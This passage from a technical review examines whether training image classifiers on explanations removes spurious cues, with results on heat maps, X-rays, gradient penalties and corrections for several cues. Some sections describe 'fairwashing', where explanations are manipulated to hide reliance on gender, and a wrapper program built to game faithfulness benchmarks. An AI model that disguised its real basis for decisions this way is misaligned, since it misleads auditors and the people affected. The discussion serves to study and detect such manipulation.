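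Explanations sometimes became less faithful as the model's behaviour improved. When the background matched the garment in 95% of the training images, training ResNet18 on the garment alone improved its accuracy on the shifted test and increased its reliance on the garment. However, the faithfulness score fell for all six explainers. When the square matched the garment in 95% of the images, the combined method improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but faithfulness fell again.

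Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training increased the explanations' focus on the garment more than the network's reliance on it, and that the network stayed sensitive to other parts of the image. The same happens with the linear model at a penalty weight of 5. This account fits the combined method, which trains on attributions, better than it fits training on the garment alone.

The heavy weight on early steps may also have lowered the score. A network that depends on a small square can change its answer as soon as the square is removed, whereas one that recognises a shirt may keep its answer until much of the shirt is gone. The score would then fall even if both heat maps were right. This can't explain the result for backgrounds, because they are also large cues. Faithfulness rose more often in the vision transformer, where it had started lower in several settings.

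The reported gains in accuracy are probably too high. According to the main text, the researchers tried five penalty weights and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the shifted test, chosen using that same test. The best of five noisy results will often beat the baseline even if a method does nothing, so chance could account for part of the 1.6 points. According to an appendix, however, they tuned the weight on validation data. Either way, they tried the same five weights for every term, so selection doesn't explain why training on the garment alone gained three times as much as the attribution terms.

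### Heat maps of chest X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) had reached a similar conclusion with medical images in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained networks with masks of the relevant region, then compared accuracy on shifted data with the overlap between heat map and mask. To compute the overlap, they selected as many of the heat map's brightest pixels as the mask contains, then divided the area shared by the selection and the mask by the total area the two cover.

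The first experiment used artificial images containing one or two crosses. In the training images, the position of a small box matched the number of crosses, but in the test images it matched the wrong number. The uncorrected network got every test image wrong. Among networks trained in different ways, those with better heat maps also did better on the test.

The X-rays showed no such relationship. In one task, the networks had to detect an enlarged heart, and the cue was which of two medical centres had taken the X-ray. In the other, they had to detect pneumonia, and the cue was whether the beam had passed from front to back or back to front. In both tasks, the test data reversed the correlation from training. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and the overlap for heat maps from integrated gradients. Overlap depends on the size of the mask, so it isn't comparable between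 tasks.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Matched representations | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial training | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

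The third method penalises differences between the network's internal representations of the full image and of a copy with shuffled surroundings. Adversarial training has a similar aim, but uses a second network trained to tell the two representations apart. GradMask takes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores and penalises it outside the mask.

Matching representations raised the AUC for pneumonia from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. For enlarged hearts, shuffling gave the highest AUC but improved the heat maps only slightly. Viviano and colleagues conclude that good heat maps and good generalisation are at most weakly related in their X-ray data.

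The penalty may not have caused the improvement for pneumonia. In an appendix, Viviano and colleagues report a search over a wider range of settings, in which the same method reached 0.71 with a penalty weight of about $10^{-12}$. They suspect that even very small weights have a strong effect on these data. The learning rate seems a likelier explanation, because it was about 600 times lower than the uncorrected network's.

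The results also depended on the validation data, which had the same reversed correlation as the test data in the main experiment. When Viviano and colleagues used validation data with the same correlation as the training data and set the penalty weight to 1, the method scored 0.33 on the test, compared with 0.37 for the uncorrected network.

The study is therefore weak evidence that matching representations corrects a network. It is stronger evidence against judging a network by its heat maps, because the AUC rose by almost half a point and the maps did not reflect the increase, whatever caused it. The study covers only small datasets with large shifts. Both cues can affect the whole image, and Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that a network can still use cues inside the mask.

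### When plausibility goes with accuracy

Ying and colleagues argue that plausibility is related to accuracy only when explanations are faithful. They measured plausibility as the rank correlation between human and model attributions. Across their models for CLEVR-XAI, the computer-generated scenes, the correlation between plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14.

Their separate tests of each training term show that accuracy on the shifted test and the rank correlation can move in opposite directions. The table gives accuracy as a percentage and the rank correlation multiplied by 100.

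| Training | Accuracy | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 36.8 | 28.8 |
| Correct answers from the marked regions alone | 40.9 | 16.3 |
| Attributions that agree with the human ones | 41.6 | 37.2 |
| Full method | 43.8 | 22.7 |

The full method has the highest accuracy, but its explanations are less plausible than those of a model trained without feedback. The term that aligns attributions improves both accuracy and plausibility, and it raises accuracy slightly more than training on the marked regions does. This differs from the result for clothing images, so attribution terms aren't always the weaker choice.

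Ying and colleagues then looked at individual predictions. They measured faithfulness by sufficiency (whether the model stays confident when only the highlighted regions remain) and comprehensiveness (whether it loses confidence when those regions are removed). They sorted 4 million predictions into three groups by faithfulness. In the most faithful group, predictions with the most plausible explanations had about a 90% chance of being correct, compared with about 12.5% for those with the least plausible. In the least faithful group, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy.

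This doesn't contradict Viviano and colleagues. Both studies found little or no relationship when they compared whole models, and only Ying and colleagues compared individual predictions by faithfulness. Unfaithful heat maps might explain the X-ray results, but Viviano and colleagues did not measure faithfulness. The pattern in individual predictions may also have another cause. If a question is about an easily recognised object, the model may be more likely both to answer correctly and to produce a plausible, faithful explanation. Ying and colleagues also say that the trends aren't necessarily causal.

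A faithful explanation of a correct answer can look implausible when the model relies on a cue that still predicts the label. The digit classifier that relied on grey squares was 99.6% accurate on its training images, and a faithful explanation of those correct answers would highlight the squares. Such an explanation is a sign that the model could fail when the cue changes, even if its current answer is right.

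Ying and colleagues also tested which measurements on ordinary data best predict a model's accuracy on shifted data. Ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.86 with shifted accuracy. Adding plausibility and faithfulness did not improve the prediction, nor did adding measures of how the model behaves when marked or unmarked regions are missing. Adding average confidence raised the correlation to 0.91. These models were all tested on the same kind of shift, in which the common answers changed. In the clothing experiment, stronger cues raised ordinary accuracy while lowering shifted accuracy, so ordinary accuracy would have been misleading there.

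### How attribution can fall while the cue stays in use

As with the ten shades of grey square, a gradient penalty leaves a network free to change its output between the training examples. Suppose a cue $x$ is −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and the network computes

$$f(x)=\tfrac12(3x-x^3).$$

Switching the cue from $x=-1$ to $x=1$ changes the output from −1 to +1, so the cue alone determines the output. But the slope, $\tfrac32(1-x^2)$, is zero at both points, so the input gradient doesn't show this dependence.

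Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, using a small network on two-dimensional data. After training with the input-gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes didn't depend on the cue close to each training point, but it curved between the points, so the network's answer still depended on the cue. Adding a strong weight penalty straightened the boundary. They also proved, for a simpler family of models, that zero slopes at the training points don't prevent such dependence unless the function is very smooth.

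A network can also satisfy the penalty by shrinking all its gradients. Heo and colleagues tested the penalty on images in which a decoy filled the half beside the digit. They compared it with robust training, which teaches the network to answer correctly over a range of values for the marked pixels. The median gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 with the penalty and 6.7 with robust training. But relative to the gradient on the digit, it was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with robust training, so the penalty had apparently weakened the response to the digit too. Accuracy was 72.5% with the penalty, 68.1% with robust training and 96.9% with the two combined.

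Explanations can even change while every prediction stays the same. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), Anders, Pasliev and colleagues give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by

$$0.9\,x_{\text{gender}} + 0.1\,x_{\text{income}} .$$

We can see from the gradient that gender matters most. Suppose everyone pays 40% of their income in tax and the bank adds $1000\,(0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{tax}})$ to the score. This term is zero for every applicant, so all decisions stay the same. But the gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for tax, so gender's share of the total magnitude has fallen from 90% to less than 0.1%.

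Neural networks allow the same trick because real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Training determines how the output changes along those directions but leaves the slopes in other directions largely free. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a second network can match the first on all the data while its gradients closely match almost any chosen explanation. To find such a network $\tilde g$ for a given network $g$, they minimise

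$$\sum_x \lVert g(x)-\tilde g(x)\rVert^2+\gamma\sum_x\lVert h_{\tilde g}(x)-h^t\rVert^2,$$

where $h_{\tilde g}(x)$ is the new network's explanation and $h^t$ is the desired one. This has the same form as training with an explanation penalty, except that the first term preserves the old network's outputs instead of fitting the labels.

As a defence, they also propose keeping only the part of the explanation that lies along the directions in which the data vary. In the loan example, this removes the effect of the added term, and gender dominates the explanation again.

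*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) describes networks trained to produce misleading heat maps. A removal test exposed the change, because the newly highlighted pixels were less useful for the prediction than random ones.

The bank and these networks show what is possible when someone sets out to mislead. A developer who uses an explanation penalty wants the network to use different evidence, and the network can do so whenever other evidence also fits the labels, as Ross and colleagues' digit network did. The manipulation experiments therefore don't show how often ordinary corrections fail this way, but they do show that a network can have a low penalty and predict well while still relying on the cue.

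### Training and checking with the same explainer

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) applies Goodhart's law to explanations. Under this law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A score may be valid for the models on which researchers first tested it, but models built to raise that score differ from the earlier ones, and for them the score may no longer measure what it was meant to.

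Suppose clean heat maps appear for 90% of models that ignore a cue and 20% of models that use it. If the two kinds are equally common, a clean heat map raises the probability that a model ignores the cue from 50% to 82%. Now suppose that training on the heat maps raises these figures to 95% and 80%. With the two kinds still equally common, a clean heat map raises the probability only to 54%, so it is much weaker evidence that the model ignores the cue, even though the maps look better than before.

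In Friedrich and colleagues' comparison of six correction methods, most wrong-reason scores fell furthest when training and measurement used the same explainer. The clothing experiment shows that a different explainer from the same family isn't an independent check either. After training on gradients, occlusion or LIME is a better choice, because both change the input and measure how the output responds.

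Faithfulness scores can become uninformative in the same way. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) wrapped a text classifier in a program that detects whether the input is a full text, only the highlighted words or only the remaining words. The program passes full texts to the classifier. For the other two kinds of input, it outputs whatever confidence gives the best faithfulness score.

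With attention-based explanations, the program raised comprehensiveness on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for full reviews. It even raised the score for randomly highlighted words from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that the best genuine explainer in the test scored without the program.

Hsia and colleagues designed this program to exploit the scores, but some training methods also optimize models for them. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini's REFER, for example, uses training losses that reward high sufficiency and comprehensiveness. High scores then partly result from the training target, so they are weaker evidence that the explanations reflect how the classifier handles a full text.

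An explainer used in training can still reveal a failure. If its heat maps are still bright on the cue after training, the penalty hasn't achieved even its direct aim. A map that is no longer bright there should be backed up by a test that wasn't used in training, such as changing only the cue and counting how many answers change.

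## Do corrections hold beyond the cases that were found?

Suppose developers have corrected a skin-lesion classifier that relied on band-aids, and its predictions no longer change when they paste a band-aid into a test image. The correction may still fail on other data. A correction can hold in four different senses, and each needs its own test images.

| What the correction should hold for | Test images for a network corrected for band-aids |
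|---|---|
| New images with the same cue | More photographs with band-aids, mostly of benign moles, as in training |
| The cue absent or reversed | Photographs without band-aids, or malignant lesions with them |
| Other cues in the same data | Photographs in which rulers or skin markers no longer go with the diagnosis |
| New sources | Photographs from another clinic, with different cameras and patients |

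*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that the usual evaluation confirms only that a model avoids a known shortcut, not that it now uses relevant evidence.

### The corrected cue in new images

Friedrich and colleagues' tests with a few dozen masks showed that corrections extend from marked images to unmarked ones. But the type of cue matters. Dembinsky and colleagues found that a tint over the whole image was harder to correct than a square or a background.

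A correction can also be incomplete. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studied the Chinese watermarks on many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons. None of the validation pictures of cartons has these watermarks, and the standard classifier ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of those cartons, compared with 76.1% of images overall. When the researchers laid a translucent watermark over every validation image, overall accuracy fell to 49.4%. Their watermark was the Chinese word for "shortcut", whereas the training watermarks name carton factories or their contacts, so the network had learned to respond to more than one exact text.

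They then retrained the network's last layer on images with randomly added watermarks. After retraining, the watermark lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, down from 25.4, and raised accuracy on real cartons by 14 points, down from 30. The correction carried over to new images, but the network still used the watermark.

Removing a cue is an easier test than reversing it. In the earlier linear model with one cue, removing the cue lowers the uncorrected model's score from 1 to 0.1, which still gives the right answer, but reversing it lowers the score to −0.8, which gives the wrong one. The uncorrected model would therefore make no errors on a test that used only images without the cue. For the coloured patches in the ISIC skin photographs, the reversed case is a malignant lesion with a patch, and the collection contains no such images. Accuracy on patch-free photographs can't show whether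 a patch would make the network miss a cancer.

Correction can also lower accuracy on data where the cue still works. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with four planted cues: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue agreed with the label in 95% of the images. The uncorrected network was 99.2% accurate on ordinary test images but 0% accurate on its worst combination of animal and cues. A network that ignores all four cues and uses only the animals can reach only about 73%, so it loses about 26 points wherever the cues remain reliable.

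### What happens to a second cue

A calculation made for this report shows how correcting for one cue can make a model worse. The linear model now has a second cue, so that $x_1=y$ and $x_2=x_3=3y$ in the training data. Fitting the labels requires $w_1+3w_2+3w_3=1$, and the smallest weights that do so are

$$w_1=\tfrac{1}{19},\qquad w_2=w_3=\tfrac{3}{19}.$$

The true feature contributes 1/19 of the score and each cue contributes 9/19. In the shifted test, both cues have random signs, so all four combinations are equally common. The table shows the score in the direction of the label. The answer is right only if this score is positive. "Suppressed" means the cue's weight is zero and the other weights have been refitted.

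| Cues that disagree with the label | No correction | First cue suppressed | Both suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First only | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second only | 0.05 | −0.80 | 1.00 |
| Both | −0.89 | −0.80 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 100% |

Without correction, the two cues cancel when they disagree, so the true feature decides the answer. Suppressing the first cue stops it from offsetting the second. It also nearly doubles the weight on the second cue, from 0.16 to 0.30, because the model still has to fit the labels.

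Even a weak explanation penalty on the first cue is enough to make the model wrong when only the second cue is reversed. If the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the three contributions are in the ratio $1 : 9/(1+\lambda) : 9$. With the second cue reversed, the answer is right if $1+9/(1+\lambda)>9$, which requires $\lambda<1/8$. The exact result depends on the cues being equally strong. With a second cue of ±4, accuracy would be 50% both before and after suppressing the first.

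Alavi derives a general rule for such models. In this example, the strength $s$ of each feature is its squared size, so the true feature has strength 1 and each cue has strength 9. For a given input, the margin is

$$M = s_{\text{true}} + \sum_{\text{agreeing}} s_j - \sum_{\text{disagreeing}} s_j,$$

where the sums cover only the cues that nobody has corrected. The model is right if $M>0$. Suppressing an agreeing cue of strength $s_j$ therefore turns a right answer into a wrong one when $0<M\le s_j$.

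Corrections never worsen the worst case, in which every remaining cue disagrees with the true feature. In the example, the margin in that case rises from −17 to −8 after one correction and to 1 after two. Developers also don't have to find every cue, because the model is right in all cases once the true feature outweighs the remaining cues combined.

Alavi used AI tools to draft the proofs and an independent model-based review to check them. Simulations with linear models tested 19,200 predictions about whether accuracy would rise, fall or stay the same, and 99.4% were right. The corrections in these experiments are edits that randomise a cue, but in the linear model they have the same effect as a very strong explanation penalty.

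### Experiments with several cues

The networks trained on cats and dogs largely followed the rule. Alavi found that when one cue agreed with the label and another disagreed, correcting for only the first lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average. In a version with eight cues, correcting for four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images in which only the other cues were reversed. None of the 15 combinations of reversed cues showed a significant gain, so the correction did not transfer to cues it had not covered.

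The harm was much smaller in photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, some with a watermark. Correcting for the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images with only the watermark reversed. Correcting for the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images with only the background reversed. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% after correcting for the background, to 85.8% after correcting for the watermark and to 98.2% after correcting for both. This network had been pretrained on ImageNet and presumably recognised the birds well, so its answers depended less on the cues cancelling out.

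Li and colleagues found the same pattern in UrbanCars, a set of composite images used to train models to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fireplug or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of the training images. The researchers tested four methods that use labels for one of these two cues, none of them based on explanations. Training on equal numbers of images with each kind of object removed the loss of accuracy on images with an unusual object, but the loss on images with an unusual background grew from 15.4 to 60.2 points.

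All four methods increased the loss from the unlabelled cue, whichever cue had labels. But when both cues were unusual, all four methods reduced the loss, which agrees with Alavi's rule about the worst case. Someone who looked only at worst-group accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the new errors.

The evidence from natural cues is weaker. When Li and colleagues retrained ResNet-50's last layer on ImageNet pictures with altered textures, the accuracy gained on cartons by adding a watermark rose from 30 to 36 points. This is a difference of three images, since ImageNet has 50 validation images per class. The accuracy lost by changing the background rose from 5.2 to 5.7 points. Both changes are in the expected direction but much smaller than those for the planted cues.

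To correct for several known cues at once, Li and colleagues train a separate last layer for each kind of edited image, such as images with a new background. Another small classifier estimates which kind of edit a test image resembles and weights the last layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the drop in accuracy from unusual backgrounds to 2.1 points, from unusual objects to 2.7 points, and from both together to 5.9 points. Developers still have to know which cues to edit.

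The dark corners that surfaced in Friedrich and colleagues' skin photographs may be a natural example. The penalty on coloured patches may have increased the network's reliance on dark corners, or only made an existing reliance easier to see. One could test this by darkening the corners of clean photographs and comparing the effect on the network before and after the correction.

### Redundant cues can hide from tests

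Changing a cue and counting how many answers change can fail to show that a model relies on the cue if other cues support the same answer. In the uncorrected model with two cues, reversing the first cue on a typical training example lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.05 but doesn't change the answer, so the count is zero even though the cue supplies almost half of the original score.

This also happened in Alavi's network with eight cues. A test based on changed answers found no cues in three of five training runs, while one based on changes in the score found all eight. An edit unrelated to any spurious cue can also change the score a lot, so the test needs a control edit of the same kind, such as replacing one land background with another. Without such controls, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 irrelevant edits on other datasets.

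A remaining cue also makes counterexamples riskier. Suppose an edit randomises the first cue in the linear model but accidentally reverses the true feature too, and the example keeps its old label. The second cue is now the only feature that agrees with every label. If training has to fit all the examples, including the faulty one, the smallest weights are $w_1=w_2=0$ and $w_3=1/3$, so the model uses only the uncorrected cue.

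In the bird photographs, Alavi corrected for the background and replaced the bird with one of the wrong class in 5% of the edited images. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Networks corrected for both cues tolerated more faulty edits.

### Data from new sources

Images from a new source can differ in camera, lighting and objects but still have the same link between a cue and the label. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection with up to 2 billion images. Versions of the model CLIP, trained on LAION or another huge web collection, correctly recognised ImageNet's cartons 12 to 16 percentage points more often when the pictures had a watermark. Good accuracy on another web collection would therefore be weak evidence that a model ignores watermarks.

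Hong, Chen and colleagues, in *From Attribution to Action*, tested explanation-guided training across sources. Their method, ALIGN, needs no human masks. A small network called the masker marks a region $M(x)$ of each image $x$, and the classifier trains to make its Grad-CAM maps match these masks. The two networks take turns training. If $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label, the masker's main loss is

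$$\Big(1-\big[f_y(M\odot x)-f_y((1-M)\odot x)\big]\Big)^2.$$

If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 from the marked region and 0.2 from the rest of the image, the loss is $(1-0.7)^2=0.09$. Other terms in the loss keep the region small and smooth.

This loss does not distinguish the object from a spurious cue. If every training picture of a carton has a watermark, a mask over the watermark can satisfy the main loss just as well as a mask over the carton, and the preference for small regions favours the watermark. ALIGN should therefore help more against distracting backgrounds than against small cues that reliably appear with the object.

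The main test used VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs with the same five classes. Hong and colleagues trained a network on one collection and tested it on the other three. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over those three.

| Trained on | Ordinary training | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| LabelMe | 71.2 | 77.2 |
| Caltech101 | 44.2 | 46.6 |
| SUN09 | 65.9 | 63.0 |
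| Average | 64.6 | 65.9 |

ALIGN did better than ordinary training in 8 of the 12 pairs of collections, but the average gain is only 1.3 points and depends on the networks trained on LabelMe. The other three methods in the comparison that train on explanations averaged between 60.5% and 64.2%, slightly worse than ordinary training. The paper doesn't report how much these results varied between training runs or identify the cues that ALIGN made the networks ignore.

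Hong and colleagues also used Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four locations. The reported figures come from models trained and tested at the same location, so they don't measure performance at new ones. ALIGN was more accurate than ordinary training at three of the four locations.

To test whether poor masks can do harm, the same study replaced the masker with SAM, a general program that outlines objects but isn't tailored to the task. SAM sometimes outlines the surroundings instead of the object, or returns an almost empty mask. On six of the eight sets of photographs, training with SAM's masks gave lower accuracy than training without mask guidance. External masks helped only on some sets and measures, though the paper describes them as an improvement.

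A third version used each pixel's brightness as the mask, which carries no deliberate information about the object. It was more accurate than the version with SAM masks on six of the eight sets, and it nearly matched ALIGN on VOC2007 (86.90% against 86.91%). This result, like the one with meaningless feedback in visual question answering, shows that a gain from explanation-guided training may not come from the content of the masks. These tests used photographs from the same sources as the training data.

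Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combine mask guidance with training on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to cause errors. Their loss penalises a network if such a change alters its predictions or its Grad-CAM map, or if the map departs from a mask of the relevant region. They report consistently better accuracy than competing methods on ordinary images, a 37% gain in accuracy on adversarial images and a 16% increase in training time. The relevant measure is accuracy on photographs from unfamiliar sources. The adversarial gain is poor evidence of this, because changes too small for people to notice can't replace a forest with a street or one camera with another.

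For medical images, a new source often means a new hospital. In Bender and colleagues' tumour task, the hospital is the spurious cue, so the results show whether a network still treats signs of a particular hospital as evidence of a tumour. They don't show how well the network would do at a hospital that supplied none of its training images and uses different scanners and staining.

### Remedies that don't use explanations

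Developers can also correct a model with group labels, which record the class and the cue for each image, such as "waterbird on land". Group-robust training (group DRO) minimises the average loss of the group on which the model does worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one image. If a network does well on waterbirds on water but badly on waterbirds on land, training concentrates on waterbirds on land until another group becomes the worst.

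Last-layer retraining keeps the features that a network has learned and refits only its last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group. It assumes that the network has learned the right features but gives them too little weight. Alavi tested this assumption by retraining only the last layer on edited images. In the pretrained bird network, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7%, close to the 98.2% achieved by retraining the whole network. In the cat-and-dog network, which had been trained from scratch, it gave only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network.

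Like deletion, group methods need images that contradict the cues. If four cues each disagree with the label in 5% of images, all four disagree in about 6 images per million, so the 8,000 training images of cats and dogs would contain 0.05 such images on average. On this task, worst-group accuracy was 34.4% with Group DRO, 43.6% with last-layer retraining and 71.3% with edited images.

Bender and colleagues compared group DRO and last-layer retraining with two methods from explanation research, which project out a cue's direction or penalise sensitivity to it. All four methods received the same perfect group labels. The table shows average accuracy over the groups, in per cent, on the same five tasks as before.

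| Method | Square | Smiling | Blond hair | Tumour tissue | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Group DRO | 61.3 | 56.3 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 79.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| Projection | 78.6 | 65.9 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| Penalty along the direction | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |

The penalty along the cue's direction does better than group DRO on all five tasks, though by less than two points on blond hair and follicles. It does better than last-layer retraining on every task except blond hair. This is good evidence for such penalties when data are scarce. But the group labels had already identified the cue, so the comparison doesn't measure how useful heat maps are for finding it.

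The choice of correction method matters less when the network was pretrained on suitable data. On the tumour task, counterfactual teaching was 6.8 points more accurate than last-layer retraining for a network trained from scratch. For UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images, the difference was 1.6 to 2.3 points. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes correction after pretraining as an open problem and notes that researchers rarely compare methods developed under different names.

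In Alavi's comparison, the results depended heavily on the quality of the edited images. With exact edits, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.5% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars, compared with at most 92.2% and 86.9% for methods that used group labels. When an image generator made the edits, a method that used group labels did better on five of six datasets. Only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the automatic check had changed the background as intended. The annotation work also differs, because exact edits need either outlines of the objects or images built from separate parts.

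That method uses captions instead of heat maps to find candidate cues. It compares captions of images that the model gets wrong, or is unsure about, with captions of images that it classifies confidently and correctly, then edits the images to test each suspected difference. Alavi reports that it identified the background in Waterbirds, both cues in UrbanCars and gender in a hair-colour task. Under scoring rules fixed in advance, it succeeded on four of five datasets by a lenient standard and on two by a strict one.

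Finding the cue isn't always necessary. Training on all 12 available kinds of rewritten text gave 64.7% accuracy on the sentence-pair test HANS, compared with 62.8% when the method selected which kinds to use.

### Explanations or more labels for the same money

*Machine Learning from Explanations* prices a label at 1.2 cents and a box around the relevant region at 3.6 cents. The paper treats an explained image as three times as expensive as a labelled one, but its method needs both the label and the box, which together cost 4.8 cents. An explained image therefore costs as much as four labelled ones, if the images themselves are free.

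For $2.40, a developer could buy 50 explained images or 200 labelled ones. When the task was to tell whether a triangle points up or down, the explained images gave 83.9% accuracy and the labelled images 82.7%. The advantage was larger for the drawings of foxes and cats, where 50 explained images gave 75.0%, while labels alone gave 62.1% with 100 images and 70.7% with 300. This advantage had disappeared by 300 explained images, which gave 84.8% and cost as much as 1,200 labels. Labels alone gave 83.7% with 1,000 images and 88.1% with 1,500. In Joshi and colleagues' timing experiment on film reviews, highlights also helped most on a small budget.

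Explanations have a clearer advantage when a spurious cue appears in every training image. In one test, every fox image had a square in one corner and every cat image had one in a different corner. Training with labels alone gave 62.0% accuracy on clean images with 50 training images and 60.1% with 1,000. Fifty images with explanations gave 72.9%, at a fifth of the price of 1,000 labels. More labels couldn't help because every new image repeated the same link between square and animal.
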